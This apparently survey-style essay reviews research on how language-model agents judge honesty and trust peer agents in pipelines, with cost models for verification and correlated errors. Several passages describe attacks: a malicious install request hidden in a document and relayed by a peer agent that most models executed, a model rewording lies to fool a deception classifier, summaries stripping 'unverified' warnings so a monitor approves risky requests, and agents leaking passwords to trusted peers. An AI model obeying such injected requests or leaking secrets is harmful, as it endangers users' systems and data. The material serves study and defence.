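Models may judge badly because written lies look like written truths. Velutharambath and colleagues collected arguments in German and English from people who also reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its author did not believe it, whether or not it was true. Features that earlier researchers had linked to lying, such as vague wording and fewer first-person pronouns, did not correlate significantly with deception in these texts. Models that performed well on other collections performed near chance on this one. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that earlier successes came largely from quirks in how researchers had gathered their examples. This could apply to the hotel reviews, because people were asked to write the fakes, while real guests wrote the genuine ones.

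A much broader review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), pooled results from 3,653 classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to sort texts as true or deceptive. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an even split of truths and lies. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods.

That average is too high to be due to chance, but there are reasons to doubt it would hold elsewhere. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Estimated accuracy was 76% for classifiers tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, compared with 81% for the usual test within one dataset. When nine in ten statements belonged to one class, the classifiers averaged 83.6%, less than the 90% they would have scored by always choosing that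 class. An agent in a pipeline also rarely has a labelled set of its peers' past lies to learn from.

Both findings can be right if only some lies leave traces. Someone who invents a personal experience has no memory to draw details from, whereas someone who argues for a view they reject can use the same techniques as a sincere debater. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to high-stakes lies.

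Even where a cue exists, rewriting can remove it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones, with 78% accuracy. People and the model Llama 3.3 then reworded stories to change how the classifier classified them, with up to ten attempts and feedback after each. Llama got 90.6% of the invented stories classified as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It got only 4.2% of the true stories classified as invented, compared with 52.2% for people.

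When Llama was asked for a plain paraphrase, with no mention of lying, a single rewrite led the classifier to label 35.4% of the lies as true and less than 1% of the truths as lies. Pfründer and colleagues point out that translation or summarisation might have the same effect. Agents in a pipeline constantly summarise one another's text, so a lie could come to look more honest as they pass it on, without any agent intending this. That is still a guess, because the experiment attacked a single trained classifier and not a language model acting as a judge. It also used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence, so some loss of confidence after any change was likely.

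### Why models might lean towards "true"

Markowitz and Hancock suggest that models pick up truth-bias from human writing, because people mostly believe one another. This is consistent with a moderate bias, but it does not explain why early chatbots judged statements to be true so much more often than people did. It also does not easily explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from OpenAI, differed by about 40 percentage points on the same reviews.

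Barkett and colleagues favour agreeableness, or sycophancy, as the explanation for these results. This is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and models can acquire it in training because the people who rate their answers often prefer agreement. But a user who asks whether a stranger's hotel review is honest has expressed no opinion to agree with. Agreeableness could explain the results only if it extended to any text in the prompt, which the study did not test.

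Models also seem to confuse correctness with honesty. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this, since developers often treat honesty as factual accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues found evidence of the confusion in the reasons that a small model, Mistral, gave for its mistaken judgments. It often labeled deceptive texts truthful because their facts seemed right, and honest texts deceptive because their facts seemed wrong.

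Mistral also misjudged facts. In one set of examples, some people argued that camels store fat in their humps and others argued that they store water. Mistral judged all of them truthful and described both claims as accurate in its explanations. This failure is more worrying for a pipeline than missing a lie, because it would let through an honest agent's mistakes as easily as a liar's false claims.

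None of these experiments isolates a cause, and Barkett and colleagues think doing so will require looking inside the models. The reversals between settings are evidence against a single built-in tendency to believe. It seems more likely that a model with little evidence relies on its training, the prompt and the situation, which often lead it to answer "true" but can lead it to answer "lie".

### From human statements to messages between agents

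These results don't apply directly to pipelines, because the judges were reading people's statements, the falsehoods were lies, and the experimenter had asked the judges about honesty.

Evidence on lies told by models is thinner, and much of it comes from Werewolf, a party game in which "wolves" pose as villagers. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took statements from games between 12 models and asked five model judges which side each speaker was on. After seeing two labelled examples from each side, the judges were right 60.8–70.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study did not check whether the statements were true. A wolf can state a fact and a villager can be wrong, so the judges were recognising how wolves talk rather than whether a statement was a lie.

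In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), the players judged each statement, and the paper reports that they were 52% accurate. This is weak evidence because the speakers labeled their own statements as deceptive or not, and because the paper gives the total number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say something false is not lying if it has come to believe the statement or is repeating it by rote. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers denied. One model reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine word endings in a French translation, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

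A judge model that could read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of truth accuracy and lie accuracy) of 0.82. Three other detectors, which used the models' internal activity or the probabilities they assigned to answers, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues caution that the 0.82 is partly due to their having selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. A peer agent usually sees only the sender's final message, so it would be in a worse position to detect lies than any of these detectors.

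A model judge can accept honest errors as readily as lies. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well models check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These rates are close to GPT-4.1's on the hotel reviews. The paper calls this "agreeableness bias", a name that describes the pattern without explaining its cause.

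Other judges reject too many true statements. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small models decided which claims another model should learn from. They rarely accepted a false claim, but they rejected every true claim that came without a source. They also rejected most legitimate updates to information they already had, even when the prompt said that the source was correct. A judge like this would keep many errors out of a pipeline, but it would also block much of the new information the pipeline is meant to pass on.

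Whether the model is asked to judge honesty is probably the most important difference between these experiments and an agent's ordinary work. In Markowitz and Hancock's experiment, GPT-4 did not suspect deception when nobody asked it to judge honesty. This result is the closest of these to default trust, but it comes from one model that is now old. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) defines a test that would suit a pipeline better. The model gets a question with a flawed premise and passes if at least one passage of its output identifies and explains the flaw. An analyst agent would pass if it computed the cost ratio and added that the cost figure contradicts another number in the same message. If models resemble people here, their lie accuracy in ordinary work is lower than any figure obtained by asking them to judge honesty.

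## Whether a message from another agent is believed more than one from elsewhere

An experimenter can test whether models trust other agents more than other sources by sending the same model the same message several times and changing only the stated sender. Few studies do exactly this. The most striking result, that models obey a peer agent more readily than they obey a user, comes from an experiment that also changed the wording and the receiver's instructions. Better-controlled experiments suggest that labeling the sender a "teammate" makes little difference to whether a model adopts a claim, while a label such as "expert" can make a large difference.

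### Harmful requests from users, documents and peers

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from mid-2025 as agents that could run commands on a computer. They tried to get each model to install a harmful program by three routes. In the first, the request came from the user. In the second, they hid it in a document that the agent looked up while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document but could not run commands, so it passed the request to another agent that could. They used six versions of the request and tried each up to three times on each model.

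Of 18 models, 17 (94.4%) carried out the request when it came from the user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from a document and all 18 when it came from a peer agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused it from the document, and Llama 4 also refused it from the user. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety standards to them.

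These percentages count a model as vulnerable if it gave in even once, which pushes all three figures towards 100%. Counting every pairing of a model with a version of the request gives a less dramatic picture:

| | User | Document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that obeyed at least once | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Pairings of model and version that succeeded | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |
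| Manipulative wording around the request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receiver's stated role | Assistant to users | Assistant to users, with documents | Assistant "invoked by other agents" |
| Models that obeyed when given only a narrow tool | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For two of the six versions, more models obeyed the user than obeyed the peer. Some of the peer route's failures may have occurred because the document didn't deceive the first agent, so that agent passed nothing on.

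Requests from users and documents also used urgent, manipulative language meant to override the model's caution, while the first agent sent its peer only the bare command. Lupinacci and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent needs little persuasion to obey a peer. The manipulative language may also have made the other requests look suspicious, since the models that refused them had recognised them as malicious. In that case, the peer's message succeeded partly because it looked more ordinary.

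The receiver's standing instructions also differed between the two routes. In the user route, they described a technical assistant whose users might send commands, while in the peer route they described one that is "invoked by other agents to complete specific operations". An agent with the latter role has a reason to do what a peer asks, regardless of how much it trusts other models. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design isolates trust between agents because each agent's internal structure stayed the same, but the instructions changed. To isolate trust, they would have needed to keep the role and the wording fixed and change only the sender.

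A follow-up test also counts against a simple preference for peers, because a narrower tool made models less likely to obey a peer than a user or a document. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only check a network connection. All three still obeyed the user and the document, by attaching the harmful command to the address they were supposed to check. None obeyed the peer; they took the address from its message and ignored the rest. When given a tool with more options, all three obeyed the peer again.

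So the receiver's role may explain much of the result, though the experiment cannot show how much. The practical danger remains either way, because developers often set up a subagent to carry out an orchestrator's requests, and the experiment shows that an agent in that position will usually carry out a harmful request too.

### The same claim under different labels

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment on claims. One agent drafted an answer and a second agent gave the final one. The second agent saw the draft and also had its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database. The researchers identified the questions it could answer correctly from the evidence alone, then checked how it answered them when it also saw the draft.

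Across five receiving models and five sets of questions, the receivers changed 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%) to wrong ones after reading the draft. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. In 77 of 82 such changes that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the draft's wrong answer. Receivers made far fewer of these changes when they tried again without a draft. On the database questions, for example, GPT-4o mini changed 17 right answers to wrong ones with the draft and 2 without it.

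Gong and colleagues then presented the same draft as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. The receivers gave up correct answers at similar rates in all three cases, with differences small enough to be chance. On the question set with the most data, further tests put any effect of the label within five percentage points for GPT-4o mini and one of DeepSeek's models. The results for a third model were less certain because it seldom gave up a correct answer under any label.

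Explicitly telling the receiver to prioritize the evidence did not help either, nor did letting it commit to an answer before it saw the draft. The draft's conclusion did matter. The researchers reversed the conclusions of some drafts while keeping their citations and layout. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they corrected a wrong one.

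Receivers in this experiment went wrong about as often when a claim was marked "unverified" as when it was not, even though they had the evidence needed to answer correctly. This is discouraging for any scheme that relies on such marks at a handoff. The experiment is also the clearest evidence against the idea that agents give each other extra trust, since a "teammate" label did not make receivers more likely to believe a claim.

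### Experts, friends and other models

Some source labels change what models accept. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes/no questions about short passages, general reasoning and moral judgement, 300 of each kind. Each prompt said that several friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each group, so the label didn't help predict whether it was correct.

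When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer about a passage, the four models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the nine were language models. The gap was about as wide for general reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%) and for moral judgement (63.9% against 38.7%). Even the lower figures overstate the influence of other models, because the four models got 10–12% of the passage questions wrong with no help, and any mistake on a yes/no question will match a wrong suggestion.

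Nine sources in agreement also exert the pressure of a majority, so in a second experiment Bajaj and Tiganj set one human against one language model that always disagreed with the human. The tested models rarely changed the answer they had given alone. When they did change it and the human was an expert, they sided with the expert 81–95% of the time, depending on the kind of question. When the human was a friend, they sided with the friend only 28–40% of the time and otherwise with the other language model.

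The models therefore favoured expertise, not people in general. The experiment didn't include a language model described as an expert, so it doesn't show how much models would trust an agent with an impressive title. This gap matters for pipelines because developers often give agents titles such as "senior financial analyst".

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared AI peers with people who had no particular expertise. Twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. They switched to it 17.4% of the time when the peers were AI assistants, 11.8% when they were human and 13.3% when they had no label. The higher rate for AI peers may reflect group membership as well as a preference for AI systems, because the prompt told the model that some participants were AI assistants "like you". A meaningless division into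 blue and green groups had a larger effect, with models following their own colour 16.4% of the time and the other colour 4.2% of the time.

Bajaj and Tiganj's results are compatible with those of Soffer and colleagues. In both, models gave other models at least as much weight as they gave ordinary people, and Bajaj and Tiganj found that models gave experts much more weight than either. The preference for AI peers is fragile. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, the rate for unlabelled peers halved to 6.7% and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

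### Obeying and believing

Bajaj and Tiganj found that other models carry less weight than experts, while Lupinacci and colleagues found that every model tested gives in to a peer. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons: Bajaj and Tiganj compared other models with experts and friends, and Lupinacci and colleagues compared peers with users and documents. An agent could rank an expert's opinion above a peer's and still carry out everything the peer asks.

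The two studies also measured different behaviour. Bajaj and Tiganj recorded which answer a model gave, while Lupinacci and colleagues recorded whether it carried out an action. A model can do what it is asked without believing what the sender implies. Five of the models that installed the harmful program for a user had already identified the request as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues attributed this to the request's urgent wording and to the models having a tool for the job, which they seemed to treat as permission to use it.

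The sender's role also differed. In Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts, the questioner passed along another model's answer as information, and the receiving model still had to answer the questioner. In the peer route, the peer made the request, and the receiver's job was to serve it. That gave the peer authority, so the receiver could comply without believing the peer.

In a pipeline, obeying another agent often has the same effect as believing it. If the researcher agent writes "compute the cost ratio using costs of $71.2 billion", an analyst that follows the instruction bases its calculation on the wrong figure. Experiments on belief may therefore understate how far false claims can spread through instructions. Making an agent more sceptical of its peers' answers also doesn't necessarily make it more careful about following their instructions.

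*The Interlocutor Effect*, a 2026 study, tested what personal data GPT-4o would release in 100 scenarios that differed only in the description of the recipient. The model was less cautious with an automated agent in a pipeline than with an ordinary person, but it was also less cautious with a human engineer working on data processing. Part of the effect seems to come from a technical setting that makes handing over data sound routine, much as a role serving other agents makes obedience sound routine.

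### Personas and brand names

Developers often give agents a persona, a short description of who the agent is supposed to be. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent is more easily misled by a peer whose persona resembles its own. For example, an agent playing a software engineer might hear from a data scientist or from an artist. In one version, a single peer gave the same wrong answer whether its persona was similar or dissimilar. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted that answer 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one.

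The similar peer had more influence in all 18 combinations of model and question set that Lei and colleagues report for this test, by 2 to about 12 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than similarity. On the same exam questions, Qwen3-8B, a small model, adopted a peer's wrong answer more than 70% of the time, whether or not the peer was similar. When two peers disagreed, hiding their personas reduced the preference for the similar one, as did telling the model to judge answers regardless of who gave them.

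Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, found that agents conform more to peers that share their persona, and that they treat personas of men and of White people as less trustworthy. A persona of this kind doesn't indicate whether an agent's answer is right, so adding one for variety can change which agents' errors the others accept.

Source names that models know from training also affect their choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content but different named sources. The models' choices varied with the subject, mostly sensibly. They chose papers attributed to a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. But one small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name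 and only about half the time under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted name.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found similar preferences in 12 agents that searched for products, hotels and papers. When a worse item came from a favoured source and a better one from a source the agent tended to avoid, the agent picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, it almost never picked the worse item. Hiding the source weakened the preference, as did adding information missing from the item's description.

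That last finding may explain why labels mattered in these studies and not in Gong and colleagues' experiment. Bajaj and Tiganj's experts and Lei and colleagues' peers gave answers without reasons, and Khan and colleagues' paired items differed only in their source, so the receiver had little except the label to judge by. Gong and colleagues' drafts came with reasoning and citations, and the receiver had its own evidence. A label would plausibly count most when a message contains little else, though "teammate" and "unverified tool" may also just be weaker labels than "expert" or a famous name. Many messages in a pipeline are conclusions without reasons, so their labels could matter.

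Instructions to ignore the source reduced the effect of personas in Lei and colleagues' study, but Khan and colleagues found them largely ineffective against preferences for known outlets. An outlet's reputation may be harder for a model to ignore because the model learned it in training, while a persona exists only in the prompt.

A label can also affect which messages an agent receives. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator could see each subagent's model family, and one of the available responses was risky. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the displayed families were correct, and in 74.6% when the experimenters swapped them. Checking incoming messages would not correct this, because the orchestrator may never have requested the safer response.

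### Trust built in conversation

Agents that exchange several messages can develop something like a relationship. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of creating one between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3). They let the copies make small talk for a few turns, inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, or gave the receiver a system prompt that described a long and good collaboration.

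They then measured trust in three ways. The receiver filled in a questionnaire, taken from research on couples, about how dependable and predictable its partner was. In investment games, the receiver decided how much of a sum of up to $100,000 to entrust to its partner. In a persuasion test, the partner argued against the receiver's usual answer to a contentious question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere.

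The persuasion test comes closest to measuring default trust, because it shows whether the receiver accepts a claim. All three ways of building trust made the receivers easier to persuade, even though the wording of the arguments didn't change. Small talk about digital art has no bearing on the moon's atmosphere, so the receivers were giving weight to something irrelevant. A hostile agent could exploit this by being friendly before making a false claim.

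Telling the receiver only that its partner was another AI had much less effect than describing a specific relationship. Buyl and colleagues conclude that models do not trust a partner just because it is an AI. This agrees with the failure of the "teammate" label in Gong and colleagues' experiment, and counts against the idea that models have a built-in loyalty to other AIs.

The three measures gave conflicting results. Methods that raised questionnaire scores did not reliably raise investment or persuasion, and sometimes coincided with lower results on them. Small talk made DeepSeek-V3 invest less when the stakes were high. One weakness of the questionnaire was that the partner itself asked the questions, and a sycophantic model will give flattering answers.

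*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found a similar mismatch in older models, which rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but mostly chose the algorithm when they had to pick whose prediction to rely on. This preference was weakest in predicting heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. A developer will learn more about how far an agent trusts its peers by sending it false messages and watching what it does than by asking it.

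## When accepting messages without checking is the better policy

An agent that accepts every message is right as often as its peers are. If they are nearly always right, an agent that checks each message itself can easily do worse, because it will reject some of the many true messages to catch a few false ones. Checking is the better policy only when false messages are common or harmful enough to outweigh the loss of the true messages it rejects.

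### The Park–Levine model

In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine published a model that predicts how accurate judges will be in a lie-detection experiment. It uses the earlier formula for overall accuracy, with p as the share of messages that are true:

accuracy = p × truth accuracy + (1 − p) × lie accuracy

Under the model, a judge's two accuracies stay the same when p changes, so overall accuracy changes linearly with p. For a truth-biased judge, it rises as true messages become more common. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. They found the linear effect in all three, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

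Two of the models that Barkett and colleagues tested on hotel reviews show what this means for agents. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 recognised 99% of the true reviews and 10% of the fake ones, while o3 recognised 75% and 59%. The formula gives these overall accuracies:

| Share of messages that are true | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 50% |
| 67% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 67% |
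| 80% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 80% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 95% |

o3 and GPT-4.1 are equally accurate when about 67% of messages are true. Above that, GPT-4.1, the more credulous model, is more accurate, although it is much worse at spotting false messages. Out of 1,000 messages of which 950 are true, o3 would catch about 30 of the 50 false ones but reject about 238 true ones. GPT-4.1 would catch 5 false ones and reject about 10 true ones.

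At that base rate, even GPT-4.1 does slightly worse than an agent that accepts everything. A judge does better than accepting everything only if it rejects more false messages than true ones. GPT-4.1 does so when fewer than about 91% of messages are true, and o3 when fewer than about 70% are.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how either model would treat a peer's messages, which differ from hotel reviews and whose errors are mostly honest. The arithmetic also assumes that accuracies are fixed, which is doubtful for language models, since GPT-4.1 caught nearly three times as many fakes when told in the prompt that half of the reviews were deceptive.

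### From accuracy to cost

Accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. A developer deciding whether to put a check at a handoff can compare expected costs instead. The check pays when

q × h × L > c + (1 − q) × f × R

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of messages that are wrong | 0.02 |
| h | Share of wrong messages that the check catches | 0.75 |
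| L | Loss avoided by catching one | 100 or 50 |
| c | Cost of running the check once | 0.5 |
| f | Share of true messages that the check rejects | 0.05 |
| R | Cost of rejecting a true message | 10 |

The left side is the average loss per message that the check prevents, and the right side is the average loss per message that the check causes, including through false alarms. With the example values, the right side is 0.99. If an undetected error causes a loss of 100, the check prevents an average loss of 1.50 per message and is worth using. It is not worth using if the error causes a loss of 50, because it then prevents only 0.75 per message. The break-even point is a loss of 66 per undetected error.

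False alarms account for about half of the cost in this example, and for most of it when the check is less discriminating. With the hotel-review accuracies of o3 and GPT-4.1 in the rule and the other values unchanged, an error must cost about 250 to justify checking with o3, and about 300 to justify checking with GPT-4.1. If running the check cost nothing, the break-even points would be about 208 for o3 and 49 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is credulous and seldom objects, but at a 2% error rate about one in six of its objections would be right, compared with one in 22 of o3's.

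Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule. Theirs also accounts for the chance that the receiving agent makes a new error of its own, in which case catching the old one achieves nothing. But it leaves out false alarms. Without them, the break-even loss in the example above falls from 66 to about 33, so a developer who ignores false alarms will add checks that are not worthwhile. Anand and Singh also consider a check that uses few resources but relies on a tool that may be failing. If the tool has probably failed and the dependable alternative uses many more resources, the best choice in their model can be not to check at all. They tested these results almost entirely in simulation, so the results follow from the assumptions and are weak evidence of how working agents behave.

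*HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that verify citations and finds that language models cost about a hundred times as much per citation as rule-based tools. At realistic base rates, the models raise too many false alarms to be worth using unless bad citations are common or a person reviews whatever the models flag.

Because of that second condition, a developer can change the result without a better detector. R is large if the system discards a rejected message, but small if it only sends the receiver back to the source. If a false alarm only makes the analyst look at the company filing one more time, so that R is 1 instead of 10, the check in the example is worthwhile for any loss above about 37.

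### Honesty, small losses and later correction

Levine argues that trust is the better policy where most people are honest and being deceived does little harm, and that suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious". Under the cost rule, people are usually right to trust because q and L are low. Agents in a pipeline only partly meet these conditions.

Most agents have no reason to deceive their peers because they work for the same operator. Most of their errors are honest mistakes, so the receiver needs to know the sender's error rate. But an average error rate is a poor guide once an attacker controls the sender, because the attacker can falsify just the messages that matter most.

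The harm from accepting a wrong message varies within a single pipeline. A wrong adjective in a draft that an editor will read does almost no harm, while a wrong account number in a payment instruction may lose the whole payment. An agent that applies one policy to all its messages will therefore check too many of the first kind or too few of the second.

Believing without checking is also less risky for people because the truth often comes out later, through evidence or a confession. For that to happen in a pipeline, someone has to recheck the claim, and some sign that it needs rechecking has to survive until then. Hu tested whether such a sign survives by having a monitor approve or refuse requests that came with an "unverified" note about authorisation. With the note intact, the monitor approved almost none of the risky requests, but it also refused many safe ones, and one of the models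 used as the monitor refused every safe request. After two other models had summarised and compressed the note, the monitor refused no safe requests and approved 57–81% of the risky ones, depending on the monitor model.

The note had affected the monitor the way a warning affects human judges, making it more cautious about everything but no better at telling safe requests from risky ones. When the note was lost, false alarms disappeared, but the monitor approved many more risky requests, and no later agent had a reason to reconsider the question.

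### Errors that add up

A 2% error rate at each handoff can make a long chain unreliable. If each step is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, a five-step chain is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and a twenty-step chain about 67%. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same calculation to a measured rate from clinical software, where 97.08% of calls between components succeeded. Five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

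This changes where a check is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check was not worthwhile at a loss of 50 because only 2% of messages were wrong. After two unchecked steps, about 4% are wrong, and the same check prevents an expected loss of 1.49 at a cost of 0.98. This assumes that the check still catches 75% of errors further down the chain. It may catch fewer if it has no access to the source, like the reviewer in the financial-analysis chain.

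Checks also stop errors from accumulating. In Anand and Singh's model, an error persists until a check catches it. If each agent introduces an error 2% of the time and nobody checks, the share of corrupted work approaches 100% as the chain gets longer. If a check at every handoff catches 75% of inherited errors, the share levels off at about 2.6%, most of which comes from the latest agent's own mistakes.

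Real errors are neither independent nor permanent, so multiplying the rates gives only a baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recovery can improve the true figure and that dependence between errors can move it in either direction. It cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

Measurements on long tasks disagree about which effect is stronger:

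- In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual subtasks, which predicts success on about 35% of twenty-step tasks. It succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result in the long tasks.
- *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict because agents persist in their mistakes. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, against a prediction of 33%.

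The second study's averages do not support its general claim. Its ten models succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, while multiplying the short-task average would predict about 34% on the long ones. On balance, errors seem to compound less for a single capable agent than the formula implies. But a single agent can return to its earlier work and notice a mistake, while an agent in a chain that receives only a conclusion has less chance to recover. Researchers can measure this difference by planting an error and tracking it.

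### Errors that models share

Asking another model is an easy way to check a message, but models tend to fail on the same questions and often give the same wrong answer. Agreement between two models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, because two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would then both be wrong only 1% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

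Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models' answers overestimates their accuracy, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. These shared errors lower h, the share of errors the checker catches, in the cost rule. If a checker that seemed to catch 75% of errors really catches 30%, the break-even loss in the example rises from 66 to 165.

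Checking a message with a different model helps, but less than one might hope. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the losses from mistakes. Open-weight models from different families still had an error correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

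Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to measure how much structure the raw text of 38 models had in common. The pairs least alike on this measure had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance. Similarity of meaning was a much weaker predictor of shared failure. A developer choosing a second model as a reviewer should therefore measure its errors rather than rely on who made it.

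*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53–0.69 between three models that judged how real events had turned out. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

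A vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models with wrong answers too often outvoted those with the right one.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is some evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. The more consistently a model gave one answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the link was weak in most settings. It was weakest on the science questions for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model in the main study. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time,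 that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Under some conditions, unanimity is a warning sign. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) describes a case where nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and each is wrong 90% of the time. All nine are right only about 13% of the time with ordinary evidence, because at least one usually errs, while all nine are wrong about 39% of the time when they share the bad evidence. As a result, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

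Suppose, in this example, that an accurate verifier can check about a quarter of the cases. Checking the closest votes would leave 10.0% of verdicts wrong, checking cases at random would leave 9.4%, and starting with the unanimous verdicts would leave 6.7%. If the bad evidence misled each agent 80% of the time instead of 90%, the close votes would be the best ones to check. The numbers are invented, so the calculation does not show which situation is more common. But it does show that a developer needs to know whether the agents drew on the same source before treating a large majority as safe.

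### What trusted agents reveal

Trust also affects what an agent will tell a peer. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in 1,488 exchanges across 19 invented scenarios, set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. One agent held secrets such as passwords, and another asked it for help with a task. The researchers set three levels of trust through the prompt, for example by telling the first agent that it trusted the other "very much". They counted how often the first agent revealed more than the task required, which they call over-exposure.

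They also tested two defences. The first splits a secret among several agents, so that no single one can give it away. The second adds a guardian agent that coaches the holder of the secret and checks its replies before it sends them. The table gives over-exposure rates in AgentScope, the main framework in the study:

| Model | Defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
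| GPT | None | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen | None | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | None | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | Split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek | Guardian agent | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | Split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | Guardian agent | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Every model revealed more as its stated trust rose. Xu and colleagues call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, meaning that the trust that helps agents cooperate also makes them leak information. Leakage also varied by framework. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of exchanges in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen.

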